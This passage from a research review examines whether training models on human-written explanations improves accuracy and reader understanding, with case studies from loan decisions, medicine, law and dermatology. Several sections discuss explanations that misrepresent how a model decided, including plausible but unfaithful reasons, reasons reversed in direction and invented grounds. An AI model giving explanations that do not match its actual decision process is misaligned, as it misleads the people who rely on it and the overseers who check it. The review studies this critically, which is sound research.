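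The explanations were weak. People who saw only the generated explanation and the three choices picked the model's answer 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They picked the workers' answer only 52% of the time when they saw the workers' own explanations. The generated explanations did influence the second model, since replacing 50 of them with misleading ones cut accuracy from 60% to 30%.

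The gain disappeared on a harder version of the test with five choices, where the model with explanations scored 55.7% and the one without scored 56.7%. The second model sometimes chose a wrong answer even when the explanation named the right one. For example, it did not choose "dresser drawers" when given the explanation that a "dresser drawer is the only place that you can store linens".

*WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used the answer-first arrangement with a much larger model of 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Adding the word "explain" to the input makes the model follow its label with an explanation. Label accuracy was 92.3% on e-SNLI (previous best 91.6%) and 82.7% on CoS-E (previous best 83.7%). Five crowd workers judged whether each of 100 explanations supported the predicted label. On e-SNLI, a majority approved 90% of the model's explanations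 and 78% of the human-written ones. On CoS-E, a majority approved 30% of the model's and 16% of the human-written ones.

The model also needed few example explanations. Trained on all the labels but only 100 explanations, it wrote CoS-E explanations of about the same quality as before, and its e-SNLI explanations still matched the workers' wording better than those of any earlier system. Its general training had probably already supplied most of the facts, so that it only had to learn what an explanation should look like. This helps a bank with few written reasons, but much of what the model writes may then come from its general training and not from the bank's officers. Narang and colleagues acknowledge that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation, so faithfulness needs separate tests.

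Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, trained a smaller version of the same model in several arrangements. Their results imply these label accuracies:

| Dataset | No explanation | Explanation then answer | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 91.0% | 89.3% | 89.1% |
| CoS-E, three choices | 69.2% | 57.1% | 53.5% |
| CoS-E, five choices | 61.8% | 49.0% | 45.5% |

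Wiegreffe and colleagues found that generated explanations lowered accuracy by 12 points on the three-choice questions, where Rajani and colleagues had found a gain of nearly nine. A likely cause is that Wiegreffe and colleagues trained the answering model on human explanations and then gave it generated ones. Rajani and colleagues trained theirs on generated explanations, so it could adapt to the faults in them. Independent and sequential training of concept bottlenecks differ in the same way.

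Better explanations would not have fully fixed the pipeline. Even with human-written explanations, the second model scored 84.8% on the three-choice questions, compared with 90.4% when it also received the question. One explanation, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time", was written for someone who already knows the question. On e-SNLI, where the instructions asked for self-contained explanations, adding the input raised accuracy by only one point.

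These experiments provide little evidence about explanations from domain experts. Explaining why a person who is bowling cannot also be napping takes no expertise, and the workers were justifying answers that other people had chosen. A doctor's explanation may depend on years of training that neither the reader nor the model has had.

### Reasoning written by doctors

Doctors already publish detailed reasoning in case reports, which describe a patient, the diagnoses considered and why the doctors settled on one. In *MedCaseReasoning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used language models to pick suitable cases from 98,994 of these reports and separate each into a description, a list of reasons and a final diagnosis. This left 14,489 cases, including 13,092 for training and 897 for testing. Four physicians reviewed 100 of them and judged the reasons clinically relevant and true to the original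 report in 93%.

The extracted reasons were short points and quotations, so before fine-tuning each of three small models, the researchers had that model join them into continuous prose. Using the same model for both steps kept out knowledge that a stronger model might have added. Each model was then trained to write the reasoning followed by the diagnosis.

They measured the overlap with the doctors' reasoning as recall:

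reasoning recall = (doctor's reasons that appear in the model's text) / (all the doctor's reasons)

They averaged this over all test cases. They used a language model to check whether each reason appeared, and a physician who reviewed 89 of its labels agreed with 84.

| Model | Accuracy, one attempt | Accuracy, any of ten attempts | Reasoning recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.1% → 27.8% | 33.2% → 47.9% | 45.1% → 48.5% |
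| Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.4% → 24.9% | 28.7% → 42.5% | 32.4% → 48.6% |
| MedReason-8B | 24.8% → 30.3% | 38.2% → 50.1% | 40.7% → 52.2% |

On average, accuracy over ten attempts rose by 41% and recall by 29%, relative to their starting values. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) All three models also improved on 302 cases from a different source, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so they had learned more than patterns specific to one dataset.

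The clinicians' reasoning may not have caused the gain in accuracy, because the models were also trained on 13,092 correct diagnoses. Wu and colleagues compared them only with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on the diagnoses alone. The evidence that the source of the reasoning affects recall is better. MedReason-8B, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B already trained on medical reasoning written by language models, had lower recall than LLaMA until it was trained on the clinicians' reasoning.

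Recall does not penalize bad reasons. The paper's example of a perfect score is the case of a liver-transplant patient with psychosis. The fine-tuned model covered all three of the doctors' reasons and reached their diagnosis, schizophrenia. But it also used low levels of an anti-rejection drug to rule out the possibility that the patient had stopped taking it, even though missed doses would cause low levels. Longer texts also tended to have higher recall, as expected if mentioning more possibilities covers more of the doctors' reasons.

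Doctors usually write case reports about rare or difficult cases, and they know the final diagnosis when they write. A model trained on these reports learns how doctors justify a diagnosis to colleagues, which may differ from how they reached it.

### Reasoning in law and finance

Court judgments are closer to TED's ideal, because the court that decides the case also gives the reasons. For *ALARB*, Abu Shairah, AlHarbi and colleagues (2025) collected 13,344 Saudi commercial cases and used a language model to divide each court's reasoning into steps, about six per case. They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3-12B on 12,012 examples, which asked for the reasoning followed by the verdict, the verdict given the reasoning, or the reasoning given the verdict.

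On 1,329 test cases, the share of verdicts the model predicted fully correctly from the facts alone rose from 15.8% to 37.3%. When the model was also given the relevant laws, the share rose from 29.6% to 45.3%. Another language model, GPT-4o, compared each predicted verdict with the court's. The researchers did not report how much the model's reasoning overlapped with the court's, or how well a model trained only on verdicts would have done.

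Much of the gain may reflect changes in wording. GPT-4o could also mark a verdict "partially correct", which mostly meant minor differences in style and expression. Of the 21.5-point gain from facts alone, only 8.3 points correspond to a fall in incorrect verdicts, and the rest to a fall in partially correct ones. When the model received the court's full reasoning, correct verdicts rose by 14.9 points, but incorrect ones did not fall. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) supports this caution. It tested six models on questions about Bangladeshi law and found that fine-tuning changed how they answered but did not detectably increase their reliance on the law supplied to them.

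*TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* (2025), an Indian project, reported weaker results. Ten law students marked the factual passages in court judgments, and the researchers fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model to predict the outcome of an appeal and then explain it. When asked only for the outcome, the model was right about 54% of the time. An ordinary text classifier reached 61%, and always predicting that the appeal would fail would have scored 52%. Fine-tuning raised the explanations' word overlap with the reference texts from 0.28 to 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a closer match is of little use when the predictions being explained are barely better than guesses.

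In finance, recent projects have mostly used reasoning written by language models. *Trading-R1* (2025) fine-tuned a model on machine-written investment arguments designed to resemble those of professional analysts. Part of the difficulty is that financial questions and answers are plentiful but often lack explicit reasoning, as Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*. They collected or generated the missing reasoning with other models. Experts contributed more directly to *FinCoT* (Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues, 2025), in which outlines of expert reasoning raised one model's accuracy on financial exam questions from 63.2% to 80.5%. But those outlines went into the model's instructions, not its training data.

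Machine-written reasoning is cheap to produce and can train models better than human-written reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) found that fine-tuning on model-written reasoning could produce more accurate models than fine-tuning on correct human-written reasoning, even when the model-written examples ended in wrong answers. The paper attributes this to the machine-written text being closer to what the model being trained would write itself. However, the text that trains models best may not suit readers. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy for three of four fine-tuned models, but people rated it the hardest to interpret of the four kinds tested. A developer who wants explanations for loan officers therefore cannot choose training text only by the accuracy of the resulting model.

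### Auditing without a list

With free text, a bank can no longer approve every ground for refusal in advance and can review only a sample of what the model has written. The model might write that it refused an applicant because "the applicant's employer is likely to close", a reason no officer has ever recorded. This could be a sensible response to a new situation or an invention, and someone has to check which. *TathyaNyaya and FactLegalLlama* lists invented facts among its unsolved problems.

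Free text can also reverse the direction of a familiar reason. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) examined a credit-risk system in which a language model turned the output of a separate prediction model into a short explanation. The language model's instructions stated whether each factor raised or lowered the applicant's risk, but an audit still found the direction reversed in the text. The language model had not been trained on officers' explanations, but a model trained on them could make the same error. A reason code cannot be reversed in this way, although it can still be the wrong code.

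Free-text explanations also need a different score. Explanation accuracy is nearly useless for them, because a sound explanation rarely matches the recorded one word for word. Researchers first used BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 100. On e-SNLI, the answer-first model's explanations scored 22.4 against the workers' explanations, almost the same as the 22.5 the workers scored against each other, but only 35% of the model's explanations were correct.

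The opposite failure occurs on CoS-E, where explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote themselves scored just 0.5 against the dataset's explanations, while their model's scored 5.2. Many of the dataset's explanations are nonsense, such as "health complications" as the reason for filling a printer with ink. The model had probably learned some of the dataset's quirks, which a careful person would not reproduce.

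Human graders can recognise a good reason in unfamiliar words, but they are slow and expensive, so many researchers now use a language model as the judge. The result depends on the judge's criteria. In *LegalDrill* (2026), the judge marks a whole piece of legal reasoning as wrong if it finds any potential error. A text with all four of an expert's reasons and one mistake would score zero under this rule but 100% for reasoning recall. Neither score measures how serious the mistake is.

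Some checks on an explanation do not require a judge. *GRACE* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on machine-written reasoning about Canadian law and compared the model's quotations with the text of the statutes. A bank could similarly check that any salary or debt mentioned in an explanation matches the application. Such checks catch invented facts, but they do not show whether a true fact is a good reason for the decision.

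## When explanations in the training data help or hurt prediction

Training on explanations has raised label accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. A network that also predicted bird features identified species more accurately, while LightGBM sometimes lost 40 percentage points of accuracy when it had to predict more than 30 loan reasons. The outcome depends on how much information the reasons add to the labels and how much learning them interferes with learning the labels.

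### How a reason can help

A reason can split a broad class into simpler ones. Suppose a lender refuses loans under £1,000 because they earn too little, and loans over £50,000 because they are too risky. Logistic regression gives loan size a single weight, so it can learn that refusals become either more or less common as loans get larger, but not both. If the records label each refusal "too small" or "too large", the model can learn a pattern for each and approve the loans in between. A decision tree can find both limits without the reasons. That may be why logistic regression gained up to 3.2 points from reasons in IBM's loan experiments, while random forest was nearly perfect with or without them.

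A reason can also identify the relevant inputs, which helps most when there are few examples. If five refused applicants all have high debts and all applied on a Monday, the labels fit a rule about debt and a rule about Mondays equally well, but the reason "too much existing debt" fits only the debt rule. In a model that predicts both the label and the reason, predicting the reason pushes the shared layers to measure debt, which also helps predict the label. With 5,000 applicants, the labels alone would show that the day is irrelevant, and the reason would add little.

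### How a reason can hurt

Splitting a class leaves fewer examples of each part, which probably contributed to the combined-class method's losses on skin lesions. Generating explanations also uses some of a network's limited capacity. Incomplete reasons can mislead a model too. Carton and colleagues trained and tested a language model on only the words that people had marked. It became better at judging long film reviews but worse at spotting personal attacks. These gains overstate what a real system would achieve, because the model received human marks on the test texts, which a real system would not have.

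Finally, a model may rely on a good predictor that no expert would name. When Metzner and colleagues deleted the specialists' highlights from the pathology reports and trained a model on the remaining text, it identified the cancer site 88.1% of the time, almost as often as a model trained on full reports (88.5%). A model trained on the highlights alone was correct 80.1% of the time. Some of the remaining text may repeat the diagnosis, but the researchers also suspect that models use details people would consider irrelevant. Steering a model away from such details could lower its accuracy, but it might also prevent errors at a hospital where those details predict something else.

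### A task designed for explanations

*When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) presents an artificial task in which explanations supply exactly the information the model is missing. Each case is a list of 20 numbers, and the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another. The first number in the list is a code for two pairs of numbers, and the second shows which pair to count. In one example, the code 962 stands for the pairs (80, 40) and (17, 27). The second number is 1, so the first pair counts, and the label is 1 because the list has more 80s than 40s. The explanation gives the code and both pairs. Without it, a model has to work out what 500 codes mean from ten examples of each.

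After training on 5,000 lists without explanations, the model was less than 65% accurate on a task where guessing gives 50%. A version that looked up explanations from the training data was over 98% accurate. Training on 50,000 lists without explanations reached only 87%, so on this task, adding explanations to the 5,000 lists helped more than adding 45,000 lists without explanations.

The result depended on finding the right explanations. When the researchers removed the code from the lists, accuracy fell from 98.6% to 54.7%, because nothing connected a new list to the explanations that applied to it.

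The same method made almost no difference on three real text datasets. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.35 points to a gain of 0.63, and none was statistically significant. By comparison, doubling the training cases to 10,000 on one dataset added 1.3 points. But two of the datasets had just 169 and 203 explanations, so only the much larger e-SNLI was a thorough test. Many e-SNLI explanations state everyday facts, such as "Not all babies are blonde", which a language model has probably learned already.

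Hase and Bansal found that explanations did not help the model tell a real cause from a coincidence. They made both pairs of numbers point to the same label throughout training, but only half the time in the test. The model did not learn from the explanations which pair to use, and it was about 75% accurate. A model that mixed the two cues would get this score, since it would be right whenever they agreed and in half of the other cases. Giving the model only the two numbers it should count did not help either. A person would treat those numbers as an instruction, but the model had not been trained to use them that way.

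The model looked up these explanations and used them as inputs, so it did not have to learn to produce them. According to Hase and Bansal, earlier studies that did train models to output explanations found no improvement in label accuracy.

### Explanations and shortcuts

A spurious cue is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sound reason for it. In the sentence pairs used for e-SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" often appears when the label is "contradiction". A model can learn this shortcut instead of comparing the sentences.

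In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested whether learning to write explanations makes models rely less on shortcuts. They trained more than 700 models, built from six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters. Some learned to write only the label, and others learned to write the label followed by a human explanation. The researchers then tested the models on hard cases, where the shortcuts lead to the wrong answer.

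| Training data for BART-large, 1,000 sentence pairs | Ordinary test | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.6% | 73.8% |
| Labels and matching explanations | 85.7% | 75.9% |
| Labels and shuffled explanations | 84.0% | 71.3% |

Shuffling the explanations, so that each pair got one written for a different pair, lowered accuracy below the labels-only level. The gain therefore came from the content of the explanations and not from the extra writing practice. But the gain was small, equal to about seven of the 333 hard cases.

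With larger training sets, up to 100,000 pairs, explanations made five of the six models worse on at least some of the tests for shortcuts. This fits the idea that reasons help most when labels are scarce, but that idea does not explain why they would do harm when labels are plentiful, and Ross and colleagues did not find the cause. Larger models generally gained more, or lost less, than smaller ones of the same type. Results on a second task, common-sense questions, were less consistent.

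The kind of explanation also affected accuracy. On 1,000 common-sense questions, explaining why the right answer was right raised BART-large's accuracy from 48.3% to 50.5%. Explaining why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and combining both kinds lowered it by 2.3. Cutting the longer explanations to the length of the helpful ones did not remove the loss. So fuller explanations from a bank's officers may not make its model more accurate.

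### Predicting whether marked words will help

Before paying for thousands of highlights, a developer would like to know whether they will improve the model. One candidate test is sufficiency, which compares a model's confidence with and without the unmarked words:

sufficiency = P(correct label | whole text) − P(correct label | marked words only)

If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80 from a whole review and 0.78 from the marked words alone, the score is the difference, 0.02. A score near or below zero means the marked words are enough for the prediction. Such words seem likely to be good training material.

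In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) found little support for this. They trained four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, with and without an extra loss term that pushed the models' attention towards the marked words. The extra term improved the average score in only six to eight of the 14 versions, depending on the model, and sufficiency did not reliably predict which ones. For one model, BERT, the correlation ran in the expected direction, but with only six datasets it could easily have been chance. Metzner and colleagues also got inconsistent results when they used a version of sufficiency to filter out poor highlights.

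BERT's one large gain was in recognising arguments on topics absent from its training data, where the marked words raised its score by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The marks may have reduced its reliance on topic-specific words, although none of the other three models improved on the new topics.

Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining marks from several annotators of hate speech. Keeping every word that any annotator marked mostly worked better than keeping only the words they all marked. This is some evidence against discarding a reason just because only one expert gave it.

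### Reasoning before the answer, in training and in prompts

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, either to answer directly or to write out its reasoning first. Training it to reason first raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of four maths datasets, but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, the losses disappeared, so the content of the reasoning had caused them. They also examined 100 cases that only the direct-answer model got right. In 75 of them, the other model's reasoning was illogical or missed the point. For example, it classified a story about Sun Microsystems postponing a conference as business news instead of technology because it focused on the company's decision. The reasoning came from GPT-3.5, so these results may not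 apply to reasons written by experts. But most TED tasks involve classifying cases, and Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning was much more useful for calculations than for classification.

Explanations can also go into a prompt, where they affect the model's answers without any training. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four language models six solved examples of each task, with or without explanations. The averages below are for explanations written by people and by GPT-4o-mini.

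| Task | No explanations | Human explanations | GPT-4o-mini's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | 79.1% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 72.6% | 70.1% |
| Recognising sarcasm | 58.7% | not available | 80.1% |
| True-or-false logic | 67.1% | not available | 90.0% |
| Judging causes | 61.9% | not available | 65.0% |
| Maths problems | 72.4% | not available | 76.8% |

Human explanations made little difference on the two tasks that had them. The large gains on sarcasm and logic may have come mostly from the models writing out their own reasoning. Telling them to reason step by step, without examples, gave 75.2% on sarcasm and 80.6% on logic.

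Prompting with explanations avoids two problems of training on them, because it does not divide the data into smaller classes or make the network learn a second task. It also needs only a few explanations, so a bank could try it cheaply with six officers' reasons. A good result would not show that training on thousands of reasons would work, because the model would be using them differently. Explanations with the wrong content can still hurt prediction in a prompt. On e-SNLI, accuracy was about 11 points lower when Dhaini and colleagues paired the examples with human explanations written for other examples.

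### Testing the claim of "no loss of prediction accuracy"

Hind and colleagues reported "no loss of prediction accuracy" in their first two TED experiments, on tic-tac-toe and loans. That describes those results fairly, but TED lost accuracy in later experiments with LightGBM and with skin lesions, so the claim does not always hold. Anyone making the claim for a new system should compare it with the same kind of model, tuned just as carefully and trained on the same cases with labels alone.

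The test also has to be large enough to detect a loss of accuracy. If both models are about 90% accurate, measuring the difference to within one percentage point takes roughly 7,000 test cases, or fewer if the models tend to make the same mistakes. The tic-tac-toe test was far smaller. The reasons should also come from people rather than from written rules.

A developer who collects reasons to improve accuracy should also check whether more labels would help more. Metzner and colleagues compared the two on 22,012 test reports. They started with 87,252 labelled reports and added either 96,679 highlights, as separate training examples, or the same number of new labelled reports.

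| Training data | Simpler model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 88.5% | 90.0% |
| Original reports and highlights | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Original reports and new reports | 90.3% | 90.8% |

Adding highlights did not lower performance, but adding the same number of new reports helped more. This comparison does not account for the work involved, and highlighting a report that a specialist is already reading may take less time than coding a new one. Smaller batches of 100 to 1,000 highlights for common cancers generally lowered overall performance. Metzner and colleagues recommend labelling more reports when accuracy is the goal. A bank that needs explanations for its staff may still prefer to collect reasons, provided that accuracy does not fall.

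### Matching the expert or predicting the outcome

Label accuracy means something different when the label is an expert's decision than when it is a later event, such as whether a loan was repaid. Suppose a loan officer wrongly believes that people who frequently move house do not repay. The officer rejects an applicant and records the reason as "too many recent addresses". A model that learns this reason will predict the officer's decisions better, but it will also copy the mistake and may predict repayment worse.

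A model's label accuracy, meaning how often it agrees with the loan officers, can also fall while its accuracy about repayment rises, or the reverse. If officers' decisions matched actual repayment 72% of the time, as IBM's first loan rules did, a model that agreed with the officers in 90% of cases could be right about repayment 62% to 82% of the time, depending on whether its disagreements added mistakes or corrected the officers' mistakes.

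Training on actual repayment avoids copying the officers' mistakes, but the officers' reasons may then conflict with the labels. If a detail that no officer would mention predicts default, training the model to give the officers' reasons could steer it away from that detail. The bank might accept the loss in accuracy if the detail were unfair to use, but it would first have to measure that loss. None of these experiments used experts' reasons to predict a later event such as default. Metzner and colleagues' labels, for example, are codes that cancer registrars assigned, so the models' accuracy is how often they agree with the registrars.

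A bank would also find outcomes harder to test than decisions. It has officers' decisions for everyone who applied, but it can observe repayment only on loans it has made. To find out which refused applicants would have repaid, it would have to lend to some of them.

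## Whether the explanations match how their readers think

In the abstract of their 2019 paper, Hind and colleagues promised "meaningful explanations that match the mental model of the consumer", but their experiments included no consumers. The accuracy they reported measures agreement with the teacher's records, and the person who reads an explanation may think differently from the teacher.

In 2020, Hind and colleagues wrote that what counts as meaningful is subjective, so a system needs information from the consumer. A TED dataset supplies that information only if the teacher and the consumer think alike. Suppose a model gives the same reason as officer A in 96% of cases, but officers A and B agree on the reason in only 60%. The model then gives the same reason as officer B in 56% to 64% of cases. JOEL had a similar problem because its concepts matched the old fraud rules much better than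 they matched the analysts' own labels.

### Two kinds of mental model

Hind and colleagues use "mental model" to mean a person's idea of how decisions in the field work, such as what makes a loan too risky. Researchers who study explainable AI usually use the term for a person's idea of how the system works. Schrills and Franke (2020), in *How to Answer Why*, define it as an abstraction of the mechanisms a person expects a system to use. They consider it vital that the mental model fits the real system, because people rely on their model to predict what the system will do and to decide when to use the system.

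An explanation can match how readers think about a decision and still mislead them about how the model works. For example, if a model relies on a loan applicant's district but outputs "insufficient salary" as its reason, the explanation fits a loan officer's own thinking but gives the officer a wrong idea of the model. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, therefore measure agreement with people's reasons separately from faithfulness.

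Researchers can test for the first kind of match by asking readers to decide and explain a case themselves, then comparing their reasons with the model's. For the second kind, they often ask people to predict the system's behaviour. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), participants saw eight inputs with explanations and had to work out whether a classifier had judged each one forged or authentic. That task would be too easy with most taught explanations, because a reason such as "insufficient salary" gives away the decision. A better version would show readers some explained decisions, then ask them to predict the model's decisions on new applications without reasons. Researchers can also ask people to predict when a model will fail. According to *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018), people in one experiment became worse at this as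 the data and the model grew more complicated.

Few researchers have run such tests. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) found that few studies examined mental models directly, and those that did used interviews or people's own reports. Satisfaction ratings are easier to collect, but *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as how far users feel that they understand the system, and users can feel this when they are wrong. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* (Allen, Yawson and colleagues, 2024) found 26 papers on explainable AI in skin cancer research, only eight of which studied how people interact with the explanations.

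### Teaching a system dermatologists' reasons

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) is one of the most thorough tests of taught explanations on expert readers. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 close-up images of melanomas and moles with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. They chose features such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion" from an agreed list, and outlined where each one appeared. One dermatologist annotated every image, and the other 13 each covered 200 to 300 lesions, so every lesion had at least two annotators. The researchers kept every feature that any annotator had chosen.

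The annotators already knew the diagnoses, which kept mistaken diagnoses out of the data. But this also means their reasons justify a known answer and may differ from what they would notice in an undiagnosed lesion.

The system is a neural network that predicts the features, followed by a fixed rule. If the network detects at least two melanoma features, the diagnosis is melanoma. Otherwise it is a mole. This is a concept bottleneck, but the second stage is a rule that people chose, so it cannot learn to read a hidden code in the network's predictions. The training loss has two parts:

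total loss = feature loss + 10 × attention loss

The attention loss compares the areas the dermatologists outlined with the areas that most influenced the network's prediction, which a method called Grad-CAM maps. The loss falls as the two overlap more.

The system reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network trained without the annotations. With about 200 test images, a difference of one point could easily be chance, so the annotations had no clear effect on the diagnoses. They did change which parts of the images the network focused on. Its maps of these parts overlapped more with areas that other clinicians had outlined (0.48, compared with 0.39 for the ordinary network, on a scale from 0 to 1), as expected of a network trained to produce such maps.

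To see whether the reasons matched how readers think, the researchers had clinicians diagnose test images and choose features before seeing any of the system's output. They then calculated the overlap between each clinician's features and the system's:

overlap = 2 × (shared features) / (clinician's features + system's features)

If a clinician chose three features and the system chose two, with one in common, the overlap would be 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. The average overlap between the system and a clinician was 0.27. Two clinicians looking at the same image had an average overlap of 0.28.

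Chanda and colleagues call this "strong alignment", which is generous, because the median was close to zero in both comparisons. About half the time, there was little or no overlap. Still, the system's reasons resembled a clinician's about as much as another clinician's did. No system could closely match all of these clinicians, because they did not closely match each other. The overlap was 0.46 when the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, but only 0.23 when both diagnosed a mole.

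Much of the trouble with moles came from one reason, "melanoma simulator", which means a mole that looks like a melanoma. One annotator had used it for most of the moles, and because the researchers kept every annotator's features, it became the system's most common explanation for moles. Many of the clinicians disagreed with it, but it would often have counted as correct if the system had been scored against the annotations. It also had no effect on the diagnosis, since the rule counts only melanoma features. The system diagnoses a mole because it found fewer than two signs of melanoma, though the mole features it lists may describe the lesion well.

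### How clinicians responded

The 116 clinicians who finished the study were nearly all dermatologists, 82 of them board-certified. Of the 116, 109 diagnosed 15 images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone the first time, saw the system's diagnosis the second time, and saw both its diagnosis and its explanation the third time. The other seven had taken part in a pilot study and joined in the second round, so the comparison with unaided diagnosis leaves them out. The explanation named the features, outlined them on the image and described the evidence for each as strong or weak.

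| Support | Balanced accuracy | Agreement with the system | Agreement when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | not applicable | not applicable |
| Diagnosis | 72.3% | 77.1% | 63.0% |
| Diagnosis and explanation | 73.2% | 79.5% | 67.9% |

The diagnosis alone clearly improved clinicians' accuracy. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve it further, but it made clinicians slightly more likely to agree with the system. Their agreement with its wrong diagnoses rose by almost five points. That rise was not statistically significant, but the plausible range ran from a fall of about one point to a rise of about 11, so a substantial increase in overreliance cannot be ruled out.

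The paper reports that clinicians became 12% more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system 18% more, but their average scores on ten-point scales rose by only about a quarter of a point each, from 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from 6.7 to 7.0 for trust. The percentages are larger, apparently because the researchers averaged the percentage change for each image, which gives extra weight to increases from low scores. If one score rises from 2 to 4 and another falls from 4 to 2, the average score does not change, but the average percentage change is +25%.

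Some of the increase may also have come from practice. The explanations always came in the last round, and no clinicians did a third round without them for comparison.

For melanomas, clinicians' trust rose modestly with the overlap between the system's explanation and their own reasoning (correlation 0.23) when they agreed with its diagnosis. For moles, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10), which the researchers think may be due to the "melanoma simulator" explanations. Clinicians with more experience of using a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, gained slightly more accuracy from the explanations. Those who rarely used one did worse with explanations than with the diagnosis alone. This weak relationship fits the view that explanations learned from experts work best for readers who share the experts' vocabulary.

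### A second system with separate outputs

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, did find an improvement in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, first with the system's diagnosis and then, at least two weeks later, with its explanation as well. Average balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a little less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Years of experience made no detectable difference to how much they gained.

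The researchers suggest several reasons why this study found a gain when the earlier one did not. The dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust, the system was more accurate, and it showed its most confident explanation instead of all of them. Showing fewer reasons makes an explanation easier to read and more likely to be correct. But the explanations again came in the second round, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the images twice. The researchers cite radiology studies to argue that doctors remember medical images poorly, but the dermatologists could still have become more used to the task.

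The second version of the system also has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, which affects what its explanations mean. It can learn diagnoses from unannotated images, whereas the first version could learn only from annotated ones, which limited its accuracy on new images. The second version's accuracy was 86.5% on images from the same sources as its training data, compared with 83.6% for an ordinary network. On images from a separate clinic, both were about 77% accurate.

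Removing one of only two melanoma features would change the first system's diagnosis to a mole, but it would not change the diagnosis in the second system or in other two-output models. The second system's explanation is a separate prediction of what a dermatologist would say about the lesion. It can still be true and useful, but it doesn't record how the system reached its diagnosis. Chanda and colleagues wanted a classifier that offered insight into its decision-making. The change to the second system improved accuracy but weakened the link between the explanations and the diagnoses.

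The study also used webcams or a dedicated device to count the dermatologists' fixations, the moments when their eyes rested on one point. Without explanations, dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the system and 19.6 when they disagreed. In the second round, with explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Dermatologists evidently looked harder when they disagreed, with or without explanations. The additional fixations in the second round may mean that they were checking the reasons against the lesion, or only that there was more on the screen to look at.

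### Spoken reasons from a video game

An earlier experiment shows that convincing reasons can easily shape what people think of a decision-maker. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected reasons from 60 people playing *Frogger*, a game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. The game paused after each move while the player explained it aloud. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the text. The team collected more than 2,000 moves with reasons this way.

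The researchers then trained a neural network to write a reason for any move, given the state of the game. One version received only the area around the frog and wrote short reasons, such as "I move to the left so I can jump onto the next log." Another received the whole board and wrote more detailed reasons that often mentioned what might happen next.

In the first of two tests, 128 people watched videos of five moves. For each move, they rated a generated reason, a reason picked at random from the players' explanations, and a player's reason that three researchers had chosen as the best. They rated how far each reason justified the move, sounded human, gave them confidence in the frog's ability and helped them understand its behaviour. The generated reasons scored well above the random ones but below the best human ones. The random reasons were easy to beat because many of them described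 a different situation.

The second test asked 65 people to compare the two kinds of generated reason. Most preferred the detailed ones:

| Question | Short reasons | Detailed reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Which gives you more confidence in the agent? | 15 | 48 |
| Which would you want after a robot's mistake? | 17 | 46 |
| Which would you want after an unexpected action? | 18 | 45 |

Participants often said that detailed reasons would help them see how the agent was thinking. One had more confidence in the agent that gave detailed reasons because it "thinks about future steps", and considered the other prone to mistakes. But both sets of reasons described the same moves, made by human players, so participants had formed ideas about two different agents from differences in how the reasons were written. Those differences came from how the researchers had set up the two networks that generated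 the reasons. One network received the whole board, with some random noise added during training, and the other received only part of it.

Ehsan and colleagues take these comments as confirmation that the two versions worked as designed, which is reasonable for a test of style. They also say that such reasons do not necessarily reveal how an agent makes its decisions. The participants' ratings of understanding could not show whether they understood the agent. Some judged a reason by whether they would have given it themselves, which measures how well it matched their own thinking about the game.

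### Convincing reasons for wrong decisions

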